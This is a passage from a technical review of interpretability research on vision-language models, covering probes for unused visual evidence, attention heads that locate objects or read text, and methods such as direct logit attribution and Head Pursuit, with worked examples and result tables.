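Here n is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original picture, and d = 1 − n is the share in which it finds some. The other two terms are the corresponding shares for the altered pictures, measured on the same errors.

The theorem rests on an assumption with two parts:

- When the original states really lack the evidence, the probe comes up empty at least as often as it does on the obscured pictures.
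- When the original states really contain the evidence, the probe finds it at least as often as it does on the highlighted pictures.

The lower bound follows from the first part. Errors without evidence make up a share 1 − u of all errors, and the probe finds nothing in at least a fraction n_obscured of them. These cases count towards n, so n ≥ n_obscured · (1 − u), which rearranges to the bound. The upper bound follows in the same way from the second part.

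Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20% of errors on the original pictures and 80% on the obscured ones. Then at least 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% of the errors on the originals had the evidence in the visual states. The probe finds evidence in the other 80% of these errors. If it finds evidence in 95% on the highlighted pictures, the upper bound is 0.8/0.95 ≈ 84%.

The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bounds are less useful because highlighting barely changed the result. In one test, it raised LLaVA's detection from 86.5% to 88.8%, which gives an upper bound of about 97%.

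The lower bounds depend on the first part of the assumption, which nobody can check directly. It is plausible in one respect, because the researchers kept the noise low enough for the object to stay recognisable, so some evidence probably survived in the obscured pictures. But noise may also disrupt the probe in ways that ordinary missing evidence doesn't. When a real traffic light is too small for the encoder to resolve, the surrounding patches are still intact, and a red sign behind the light could lead the probe to report red. If the probe found nothing in only 40% of such cases, the lower bound in the example would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

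Some of the errors may also be disagreements about which word to use. The researchers merged the annotators' labels into a few standard ones, so beige became white, silver became grey, and octagonal became triangular. A model that calls a beige wall brown gets the question wrong, and if "white" ranks well at the wall's patches, VELens counts this as unused evidence. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, which seems high for naming colours, materials and shapes from a list. It would help to know how many of those answers people would also judge wrong.

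### Making the model attend to the object

Making the model attend to the right place should correct more errors when the evidence is present but unused than when it is missing. The researchers tested this by adding 2 to the pre-softmax attention score from every question token to every patch in the object's box, in all heads and layers. This multiplies the weight of those patches by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to one. A box that had received 5% of a token's attention would then receive 28%.

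The change corrected 25.2% of the errors where VELens had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. It also made 4.74% of previously correct answers wrong. The difference supports the diagnosis, but objects with detectable evidence may also be larger or clearer, and so easier to get right on a second attempt. Comparing errors on objects of similar size and clarity would help separate these explanations. The 12% probably includes some lucky changes of answer and some cases where the probe missed the evidence.

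The test needs an annotated box, so it is impractical for correcting a deployed model. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead uses the model's attention in deep layers to choose which regions to highlight. The method needs no training and improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. This improvement also suggests that these models often have evidence they don't fully use.

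### What the keys and values contain

VELens reads hidden states, but text tokens get visual information only through the keys and values that attention heads compute from those states. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the keys and values directly in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B.

In LLaVA-OneVision, the best set of values from any head and layer matched corresponding parts of objects in two pictures 46.1% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the projector's output. The language model therefore seems to improve the visual information it receives, although choosing the best of many sets inflates the 46.1% somewhat. In the last third of the layers, the values were less useful for outlining objects.

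The researchers then asked the full model the same problems as questions, and separately tried to solve them by comparing the values directly. For example, to match art style, they averaged the values over each picture and chose the candidate whose average was most similar to that of the reference picture. The last two rows of the table follow from their results and the number of options.

| | Matching object parts | Art style | Visual similarity |
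|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 36% | 53.8% | 79.3% |
| Values right, model wrong | 7.5% | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| Share of the model's errors with right values | 12% | 72% | 89% |
| Share expected if the values guessed at random | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The 33.3% that Liu, Kamath and colleagues emphasise for art style is a share of all questions, not of errors. Each question has two options, so random guesses would be right where the model was wrong on about 23% of all questions, which is still substantially lower. For matching object parts, however, the values were right in only 12% of the model's errors, fewer than guessing would give. The high share of unused evidence that VELens found for colours and materials may therefore not hold for other tasks.

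Some attention heads may leave visual evidence unused. Their keys for visual tokens hardly varied across 1,000 different pictures, so these heads can't be selecting patches by their content. Blocking text tokens from attending to these keys in LLaVA-OneVision's last ten layers raised its F1 score on POPE, which asks whether objects are present, from 78.1 to 81.2. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 87.9 to 89.2. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen keys in the late layers did not help as much. Blocking the nearly constant keys in LLaVA-OneVision's first eight layers reduced its score to 65.1, so they seem to serve some purpose there.

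Whether evidence is missing can also depend on the prompt. The values' score for outlining objects in pictures of a highway at night rose from 63.4 to 68.2 when the researchers put a sentence describing that scene before the picture. A sentence describing a city street in daytime lowered the score to 62.1. A model given the question before the picture might therefore encode evidence that would be missing if the picture came first.

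### Is decodable evidence available to the model?

All of these estimates assume that the model could have used whatever a probe can decode. This is a reasonable starting assumption for a linear probe. Attention heads also multiply states by matrices, so some possible head could extract anything that a linear probe can. But a trained model's heads are fixed, and perhaps none of them extracts the information that the probe decodes.

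Research on text models shows that decodable information can be irrelevant to what a model does. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property never varied in the models' training data, so it couldn't help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' states. In amnesic probing, researchers remove the information that a probe relies on and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) restates its main result, that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters for the task. The same problem arises in models that take images. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B could distinguish two tasks at any depth, apparently from their different vocabularies, while the causal effect was concentrated around layer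 5.

VELens also combines evidence from all layers, including the last, whose visual states no later layer uses. In Qwen2.5-VL, the evidence for colour rose sharply only near the end. Earlier layers must have held the colour in some form, but the text tokens may have drawn most of their information from the visual tokens before the colour became decodable as a word. Estimating the share of errors using evidence from only the early and middle layers would show how much this affects the result.

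The probe is also given the box around the traffic light, so it only has to test whether "red" fits, while the model has to locate the light first. If the model locates the wrong light, it did fail to use the evidence, but better access to the colour information wouldn't fix the mistake.

Decoding visual evidence from a model's representations is therefore not enough to show that the evidence was available to the model. By a better standard, evidence is available if some change to how the model reads the picture, with the evidence left intact, leads to the right answer. The attention test corrected about a quarter of the errors in which VELens found evidence, though some of those corrections were due to chance. Other interventions might correct more. Some errors that VELens attributes to missing evidence may also be cases of unused evidence, since *Steerable but Not Decodable* found vectors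 that reliably changed what text models did even though the probes could not decode the task from them.

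## Which attention heads look at the right part of the image?

Only attention heads can carry evidence from the visual tokens to the answer, but the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B don't all have the same function. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified a small set of heads in text models that find a sentence hidden in a long document and help copy it into the answer. Researchers have since looked for similar heads for images, such as ones that attend to the kettle in a picture when the question is about the kettle.

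### From the whole image to one object

In an early study, *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for heads that attend to the image at all. They gave nine LLaVA variants counting questions with one-digit answers. For each head, they measured how much attention went from the answer to the visual tokens and how narrowly the head concentrated it. The highest-scoring heads clustered in certain layers, mainly early and middle ones. In two 7B models, masking the 20 highest-scoring heads in the first third of the layers lowered accuracy on three benchmarks by about 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 points for 20 random heads from the same layers.

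These heads clearly matter, but a head can attend strongly to the image without picking out the object being described. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that pick out that object, which they call localization heads. They gave models a picture with a short description of one object in it, and recorded each head's attention from the last text token to the visual tokens. They then applied two tests.

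The first is the attention sum, the total attention weight a head gives to the image. Kang and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 examples from RefCOCO and set the threshold where the curve of sorted values bends most sharply, which was 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The second is spatial entropy, which measures how scattered the attention is. The researchers marked every patch with above-average attention and grouped adjacent marked patches into clusters. If cluster i contains a share pᵢ of the marked patches, then

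spatial entropy = − sum over clusters of pᵢ log pᵢ

A single cluster has an entropy of 0. Two clusters of 30 and 10 patches have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.56. Forty isolated patches have an entropy of 3.69.

For each example, Kang and colleagues listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that passed the first test. They then ranked the heads by how often each appeared on this list. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 of layer 14 ranked first and head 13 of the same layer ranked second.

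Neither test uses the object's true location, so a head could pass by attending to a compact but irrelevant area. Counting over many examples seems to filter out most such heads. In every model they examined, the attention of higher-ranked heads tended to overlap more with the object's true outline (the rank correlation was above 0.7). Choosing new heads for each picture, instead of using a fixed set, lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's share of correct boxes from 87.2% to 67.4%. With a fixed set chosen by only one of the two tests, the share was 23.9% for the attention sum and 31.3% for spatial entropy.

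### A box from three attention maps

To locate an object, Kang and colleagues smooth the maps of the three top-ranked heads, add them up and mark the patches above the average. They keep the largest marked region and draw the tightest box around it. To get an outline instead of a box, they pass the box to SAM, a separate segmentation model.

A box counts as correct on RefCOCO if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave correct boxes for 86.5% of the validation examples. Shikra-7B, a vision-language model fine-tuned to write box coordinates, reached 87.0%, and the larger CogVLM-17B reached 92.8%. The best earlier method without such training reached 65.0%. For outlines, LLaVA-1.5-7B with SAM scored 74.2%, about the same as the fine-tuned LISA-7B (74.1%) but below the best trained system (83.6%).

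These results are impressive for three heads, although much of the outlines' quality comes from SAM. A small number of heads worked best. Averaged over ten models, the outline score was 64.5% with one head, 67.1% with three and 58.9% with five.

On a related benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that only 2.9% of the boxes LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote as coordinates were correct, compared with 82.3% of the boxes derived from its attention heads. This suggests that the model has information about location that it can't express in text, though part of the gap may come from the prompt or the coordinate format. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, a later model of the same family, wrote correct boxes for 85.8% of RefCOCO examples.

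The selection method also has weaknesses. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) points out that strong, compact attention may fall on visual sink tokens, which draw attention regardless of the question. A fixed set of heads may not suit every description. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) selects heads separately for each phrase, because different heads locate different phrases in the same picture.

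### A general formula for scoring heads

Park and colleagues use the object's true location to score heads. They show that most earlier scores are versions of one formula. Let Q be the positions whose attention the researcher examines, and K the visual tokens that overlap the true box. With w(q, k) as the head's attention weight from position q to token k,

score for one picture = average over q in Q of [ Φ over k in K of w(q, k) ]

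head score = Ω over pictures of [ score for one picture ]

The researcher makes three choices:

- Q can contain positions in the prompt or positions where the model writes its answer.
- Φ can add up the weights on the object, or it can return 1 if the head's largest weight falls on the object and 0 otherwise.
- Ω can average the scores over pictures, or count how often the head is among those selected.

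Suppose a kettle covers three patches, and we score a head at two positions where the model writes the kettle's coordinates. At the first position, the head gives the patches weights of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, but its largest weight, 0.40, goes to a word in the question. At the second, the patches get 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and 0.30 is the head's largest weight. The patch weights sum to 0.30 and 0.60, so the score for this picture is their average, 0.45. With the largest-weight rule, the two positions score 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5. If the head's summed score on a second picture is 0.15, its average over both pictures is 0.30.

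Real scores are much smaller. In the four models that Park and colleagues studied most closely, at most 4% of heads scored above 0.005.

The table shows how earlier methods fit the formula. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) scores heads in text models by attention from the question, so it can include heads that find relevant text without copying it. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks for heads that read text in pictures, which it calls OCR heads. *VERA* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for heads that find the relevant passage in a picture of a document.

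| Heads | Attention from | Combining weights on the target | Combining examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval heads | Output | Largest weight | Average |
| Query-focused retrieval heads | Prompt | Sum | Average |
| OCR heads | Output | Largest weight | Average |
| VERA's evidence heads | Output | Sum | Average |
| Localization heads | Prompt | None (spatial entropy instead) | Selection frequency |
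| Park and colleagues' visual retrieval heads | Output | Sum | Average |

### Comparing the choices by masking heads

A head that attends to an object doesn't necessarily matter for the answer. Park and colleagues therefore compared the scoring choices by zero-ablating the 20 top-ranked heads and having the model write bounding boxes for RefCOCO. The next table gives the share of correct boxes. A lower share means the score found heads that matter more. The last three columns each show the result of changing one choice in the default score.

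| Model | No masking | Default score | Prompt positions | Largest weight | Selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 20.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% | 22.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 8.8% | 15.8% | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 32.0% | 45.7% | 64.0% | 37.6% |

Park and colleagues conclude that using output positions matters a great deal and that the other two choices matter little. The table supports this only partly. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 17.2% with the default score, 30.1% with prompt positions and 28.4% with the largest-weight rule. The largest-weight rule was by far the worst choice for InternVL3.5-8B. Only the choice between averaging and selection frequency made little difference in every model.

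The advantage of output positions also depends on how many heads are masked. With 50 heads masked, choosing them from prompt positions did more damage than the default in Qwen3-VL-8B (7.2% against 9.3%) and InternVL3.5-8B (10.4% against 17.0%). Scoring from the prompt seems to find many important heads but rank them less well.

The result also doesn't show that the heads have their effect while the model writes the answer, because the masking affected them while the model processed the prompt too. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two stages in Qwen3-VL-8B, using long documents that mix text and pictures. The paper selected heads by their attention from the question to the evidence. Masking these heads in both stages hurt performance much more than masking them only during answer generation. Some of the evidence may therefore reach the question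 tokens before the answer begins, as in the indirect route that earlier experiments found by blocking attention.

In a model that reasons at length, the results also depend on which output positions researchers measure. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, ranked the heads of Qwen3.5-4B by their attention to the relevant object. When the model stated a fact about the object during its reasoning, such as the colour of a kite, the top heads gave the object about three times as much attention as an equally large area of background. At the final answer, they gave both areas about equal attention, presumably because the reasoning already contained the necessary facts.

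### What a model loses without these heads

Park and colleagues masked 20 visual retrieval heads in each of eleven models. They tested the four main models on five benchmarks for locating described objects, and the other seven on RefCOCO alone. In the four main models, 20 heads are 1.7 to 2.6% of all heads. Accuracy fell by up to 80 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, though the detailed results include a fall of almost 85 points for InternVL3-8B on RefCOCO. The smallest fall on that benchmark was 56 points, for Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision. Masking 20 random heads usually lowered RefCOCO accuracy by less than 3 points, and never by more than 8.

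The random heads came from across the network, so they are a weak control if heads in the middle layers matter more in general. Wang and colleagues used a stricter control, with random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked ones. On questions about small details in large pictures, masking four top-ranked heads in Qwen3.5-4B still lowered the score by 13.2 points more than masking four random ones.

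Accuracy falls unevenly as researchers mask more heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was 79.3% with the top five heads masked and 9.7% with the top ten masked. The heads may share the task, with the remaining ones compensating until too few are left. If so, masking heads one at a time would underestimate their importance. *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (2026) masks heads one at a time to find those that locate events in videos.

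With its visual retrieval heads masked, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote boxes in the right format but usually put them in the wrong place. In one example, a masked model was asked about the colour of a bicycle and replied that the bicycle was "not clearly visible in the image".

The same heads, selected only with RefCOCO boxes, also help the models answer other questions about images. Masking them in the four main models lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 points on a counting benchmark and by 12 to 22 points on CV-Bench, which includes spatial questions. Masking random heads never lowered accuracy on either benchmark by more than about 3 points. So the heads do more than help the model write coordinates. These tasks may depend on the same heads because a model has to find objects before it can count or compare them.

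### The same heads in different models

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have different image encoders, projectors and training on images, but both build on the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the lists that Park and colleagues publish for RefCOCO, the two models share 15 of their top 20 heads. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which both use Qwen3-8B, share 18. By chance, either pair would share less than one head on average.

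Masking the heads found in one model at the same positions in its partner lowered accuracy nearly as much as masking the partner's own heads. In a third pair, built on Llama 3, masking the heads found in Magma-8B lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B's accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%. Masking the heads found in LLaVA-NeXT lowered Magma's accuracy from 68.8% to 0.0%, below the 7.8% from masking Magma's own heads. The score of zero may mean that Magma stopped producing usable boxes.

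The likely explanation is that the heads acquired their role before the language model processed any images. Li and colleagues' results on text retrieval give this some support. Of the 58 heads that scored highest in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also among the top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B. They also found that retrieval from text and from images relies on some of the same heads.

Head scores shouldn't transfer between unrelated language models, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. This probably explains why Bi and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the head scores of related models but below 0.1 between model families.

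Finding the heads takes little data, even for a new language model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 5 to 10 pictures with a box around the described object gave nearly the same top 20 heads as 200 pictures. The main obstacle is memory, since fast attention software usually doesn't store the attention weights. In InternVL3-8B, storing all the weights for a picture with 3,328 visual tokens took 34.6 GB. Recomputing only the rows needed for the score reduced this to 16.0 GB.

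### Heads that read text in pictures

Reading a word in a picture resembles copying a word from a document, so the same heads might do both. To test this, Baek and colleagues turned long texts containing a hidden passkey into pictures and asked the model for the passkey. They counted a hit for a head when the model wrote part of the passkey and the head's largest attention weight was on a patch showing it. They classified heads that hit often enough as OCR heads and compared them with text retrieval heads, found with the same kind of task in plain text.

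They conclude that the two groups are clearly distinct, because their Jaccard similarity (the number of shared heads divided by the number in either group) was only 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B. But two groups of equal size with a similarity of 0.347 would share about half their heads. There were also nearly twice as many OCR heads as text retrieval heads on average, so the similarity could not exceed about 0.52 even if every retrieval head were also an OCR head.

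Masking gives better evidence of a difference. These are the F1 scores of Qwen2-VL-7B with 20 heads masked, on questions about scanned documents (DocVQA) and about plain text (Natural Questions).

| Masked heads | DocVQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| Text retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 |
| Random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 |

OCR heads mattered for documents but hardly at all for plain text. Text retrieval heads mattered for both, though masking them in InternVL2-8B had almost no effect on DocVQA.

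*From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong et al., 2026) found more overlap when models had to transcribe everything on a page. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 to 17 of the top 20 heads for transcription were also in the top 20 for text retrieval, depending on whether the page held text, tables or formulas. Masking the top 20 text retrieval heads raised the error rate in transcribing text from 0.11 to 0.62, and masking the top 20 heads for transcribing text lowered recall on text retrieval from 0.91 to 0.36. On the object-presence test POPE, masking the shared heads did no more damage than masking random heads, so the shared heads don't seem to matter for every visual task.

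The disagreement could come from the tasks or the model sizes, since the two studies differed in both. A smaller model may have fewer heads available for separate functions. Transcription is also closer to pure copying, whereas answering a question about a document first requires finding the relevant passage. Results from Pei and colleagues suggest that finding the passage uses a different set of heads again. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking five of their evidence heads lowered the F1 score on long documents by 4.1 points on average, compared with 0.5 for five OCR heads and 0.7 for five random heads.

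### Why masking localization heads does less damage

Park and colleagues also masked localization heads, OCR heads, VERA's heads and text retrieval heads on RefCOCO. Masking their own visual retrieval heads lowered accuracy the most in all four main models. Several differences in method help explain why masking localization heads lowered it less.

Kang and colleagues selected heads by the shape of their attention and never checked whether it fell on the right object. They also measured attention from the last token of the prompt. Even when Park and colleagues used the true box to rank heads, prompt positions gave a worse ranking of the top 20 in three of the four models. Kang and colleagues recommend only three heads and found that five made a worse map than one. Masking 20 therefore mostly tests heads they never proposed using.

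The comparison also favours visual retrieval heads because Park and colleagues chose their scoring method based on how much it reduced performance on this same benchmark, RefCOCO. They showed that the heads matter on other benchmarks too, but the advantage on RefCOCO is probably somewhat inflated.

The result is good evidence that the heads with the neatest maps are not the ones the model depends on most. It doesn't make the maps less accurate. A head can reliably show where the kettle is even if the model would answer just as well without that head, perhaps because other heads carry the same information.

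Another way to test whether heads affect the answer, besides masking them, is to control where they attend. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) forced selected heads of Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to one panel of a six-panel comic strip and asked the model what was happening in the strip. They checked whether the answer described the chosen panel, which would happen by chance a sixth of the time. Their own "gaze heads" are those that attend most to whichever panel a question is about.

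| Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 60.2% | 14.6% |

So localization heads can influence what the model describes, although gaze heads influence it more. The two methods select mostly different heads. They share one of their top 10 and 26 of their top 100.

An accurate map doesn't guarantee this kind of control. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, localization heads gave correct boxes for 87.2% of RefCOCO examples, but redirecting gaze heads worked in at most 39.0% of cases. Gandikota and Bau suggest that control may depend on training the image encoder together with the language model, which LLaVA-1.5's developers did not do. Alternatively, the heads that attend to an object in LLaVA may mostly pass its location to other heads, while different heads add information about the object to the answer.

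## What does an attention head write into the model?

An attention map shows which positions a head takes information from, but later layers receive only the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Three heads could all attend to a kettle in an image, with one adding information about its colour, another about its location, and the third adding almost nothing.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that where a head attends can be separated from what it adds. What a head adds after attending to a position depends on that position's state and on W_O W_V, the product of the head's output and value matrices. This product is the same for every picture, so researchers can work out what a head would add if it attended only to the kettle, even if it never does.

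If a head gives a patch of floor a weight of 0.6, but W_O W_V turns that patch's state into a vector of length 0.1, the patch contributes a vector of length 0.06. A kettle patch with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 contributes a vector of length 0.8, despite its lower weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that separator tokens in the text model BERT received large attention weights but added little, because their vectors tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69).

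### One head's share of a logit

Since the final state at the last position is a sum and the unembedding matrix is linear, a word's logit would split into one part per component if the normalisation before it didn't get in the way. If we keep the normalisation's divisor, the root mean square S, at the value it had in the original run, each head's contribution to a word's logit is

contribution = u · o / S

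where o is the head's output at the last position and u is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, multiplied by the normalisation's learned weights. This method is called direct logit attribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the result the head's direct effect. They also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, because raising every word's logit equally doesn't change the probabilities.

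In the three-word vocabulary from earlier, the row for "dog" is (1, 0). Suppose two heads and a remainder produce the final state (2, 1), which has a root mean square of 1.58.

| Component | Output | Contribution to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1.2, −0.6) | 0.76 |
| Head B | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.25 |
| Everything else | (0.4, 1.4) | 0.25 |
| Sum | (2, 1) | 1.26 |

Removing head A would lower the logit of "dog" by only 0.63, not 0.76, because the normalisation would divide what remains by a smaller number. The state would become (0.8, 1.6), with a root mean square of 1.26, and the logit would be 0.63. Rushing and Nanda found that this happens in real text models. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, replacing the head's output with one from unrelated text reduced the divisor 91% of the time. They estimate that the smaller divisor may account for 30% of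 the compensation that follows the removal of a head, with later layers responsible for the rest.

Some researchers instead apply the whole logit lens to a head's output, including the normalisation. This rescales each output by its own length, so the result describes the output's direction but not how much the head contributes. A head could therefore score well while adding almost nothing. In the example, head A would give "dog" a probability of 0.53 and head B 0.52, although A contributes three times as much.

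### Heads that act through later layers

Direct logit attribution measures only what a head sends directly to the unembedding matrix. A head can also change the answer by affecting later layers, for example by altering the query of a later head, which then attends to different tokens.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found heads of both types. They showed five vision-language models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. By patching head outputs between the two prompts, they identified 2.5 to 4.8% of heads as important for the choice between the two answers. Setting these heads' outputs to zero at the last position changed 68 to 96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the picture itself.

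They then decoded the difference between each head's outputs for the two prompts and checked whether "red" or "blue" was among the 20 highest- or lowest-scoring words. Some heads, mostly later ones, add the answer's colour directly, and they call these writing heads. Others, which they call routing heads, influence the answer by changing the flow of information, so direct logit attribution would miss them.

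Direct logit attribution can also credit a head when later heads remove most of its output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer text model in which six heads in a later layer removed about 90% of what one early head had added. The method still credited the early head with predicting "bottom" after a sentence about the top or bottom of a cupboard. But the head's apparent contribution was the same when the researchers gave it input from unrelated text, so that contribution can't have depended on the sentence. They recommend testing varied prompts and adding activation patching. Measuring a head's total effect requires intervening on the model, as Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) do in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* by ablating many heads at once.

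### Heads that turn patches into words

Feucht and colleagues used head outputs to study how vision-language models read text in pictures. They placed random English words on photographs, asked four models to transcribe them, and applied the logit lens to each head's output just before the answer. They scored each head by the average probability of the correct word under the logit lens. The high-scoring heads were mostly in late layers. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages destroyed the models' ability to transcribe, while replacing those of random late heads did less damage.

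These heads also work on images. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers". This suggested a new lens for visual tokens. They add up W_O W_V for all the selected heads, multiply a visual token's state by the sum, and then apply the logit lens. This approximates the heads' combined output if they all attended to that one patch.

The new lens gave sensible words from the first layer of the language model, where the plain logit lens gives mostly noise. On Krojer and colleagues' test for LatentLens, it scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one of the two models on which LatentLens had done badly, and about the same on the other models. It located objects only slightly better than the plain lens. On Qwen3-VL-8B, its intersection over union was 19.0%, compared with 16.1% for the plain lens and 16.7% for random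 heads. The early visual tokens therefore contain information that these heads can turn into words, but the words don't mark out an object's exact shape.

### How Head Pursuit describes a head

Decoding a head's output on one picture may reveal more about the picture than about the head. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, look for the words that best describe a head's outputs over many samples. They use an established algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, which needs no gradients:

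1. Run the model on n samples and store the head's output for each one as a row of a matrix H. For pictures, average the head's outputs over the image patches first. The remainder R starts out equal to H.
2. For each word j in the vocabulary, take the dot product of its unembedding row D_j with every row of R, and add up the absolute values. Pick the word with the highest total.
3. Use least squares to find the mixture of all the words picked so far that comes closest to H. Each sample gets its own coefficients.
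4. Subtract this mixture from H to get the new remainder, and return to step 2.

Suppose a head's outputs for three pictures are (3, 1), (2, −1) and (4, 0). In the three-word vocabulary, "dog" has a total of 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, "the" has 2 and "cat" has 4.5, so the algorithm picks "dog". Subtracting "dog" with its best coefficients, 3, 2 and 4, leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The variance, measured as the sum of squares, falls from 31 to 2, so "dog" explains 94% of it. In the next round, the totals are 0 for "dog", 2 for "the" and 1 for "cat", so the algorithm picks "the".

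With a single sample and a single step, the algorithm only compares dot products between one vector and the unembedding rows. The logit lens does the same, apart from the normalisation. Unlike the logit lens, the algorithm takes absolute values, so it can also pick a word that the head strongly suppresses.

Refitting helps avoid lists of near-synonyms. Once "American" is in the mixture, the remainder contains nothing along that direction, so "Americans" will probably score low. For one head of the text model Mistral-7B, the algorithm returned "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". The most frequent top words from the logit lens were "American" (twice, as different tokens), "Americans", "California" and "America".

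To find heads for a concept such as colour, Basile and colleagues restrict the vocabulary to a list of colour words and run the algorithm, typically for 50 steps. They then rank the heads by the share of variance these words explain. Because the measure is a proportion, a head can rank high even if its outputs are short vectors.

### Reversing heads during image classification

To test the ranking, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and had the model classify pictures. They selected the heads using the class names of each dataset. As controls, they reversed ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, and a set chosen by average logit-lens scores. The table gives accuracy with 32 heads reversed, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

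| Dataset | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Aerial images (RESISC45) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than typical heads from the same layers. Head Pursuit's advantage over the logit lens is large for textures and satellite images but small for the other four datasets. With 16 heads reversed, the advantage is larger on several datasets, such as handwritten digits (0.28 against 0.73).

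A quarter of the ten random sets cut accuracy on traffic signs to about half or less, so using only one set could have given a misleading baseline. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) saw even larger differences between random sets when they redirected heads' attention, and they recommend drawing many sets from the same layers.

Datasets with related content also share heads. The two digit datasets have many heads in common, and reversing heads selected for digits makes the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, which often contain numbers.

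Reversing a head's output from o to −o, though, shifts the residual stream twice as much as ablating it, and pushes the model away from the words the head promoted. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B, reversing 32 heads reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. So the results may overstate how much the model normally relies on these heads.

### Removing and adding colour words in captions

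The second experiment used captions for photographs from Flickr30k. Basile and colleagues used lists of words for colours, sentiments and quantities to select heads. They reversed the outputs of the top heads to suppress such words, or multiplied those outputs by five to encourage the words. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions written by people. All the figures are shares of the model's normal values.

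| Words | 16 heads reversed: word count | Caption score | Random heads: word count | 32 heads amplified: word count | Caption score | Random heads: word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 2.44 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 4.57 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Quantities | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

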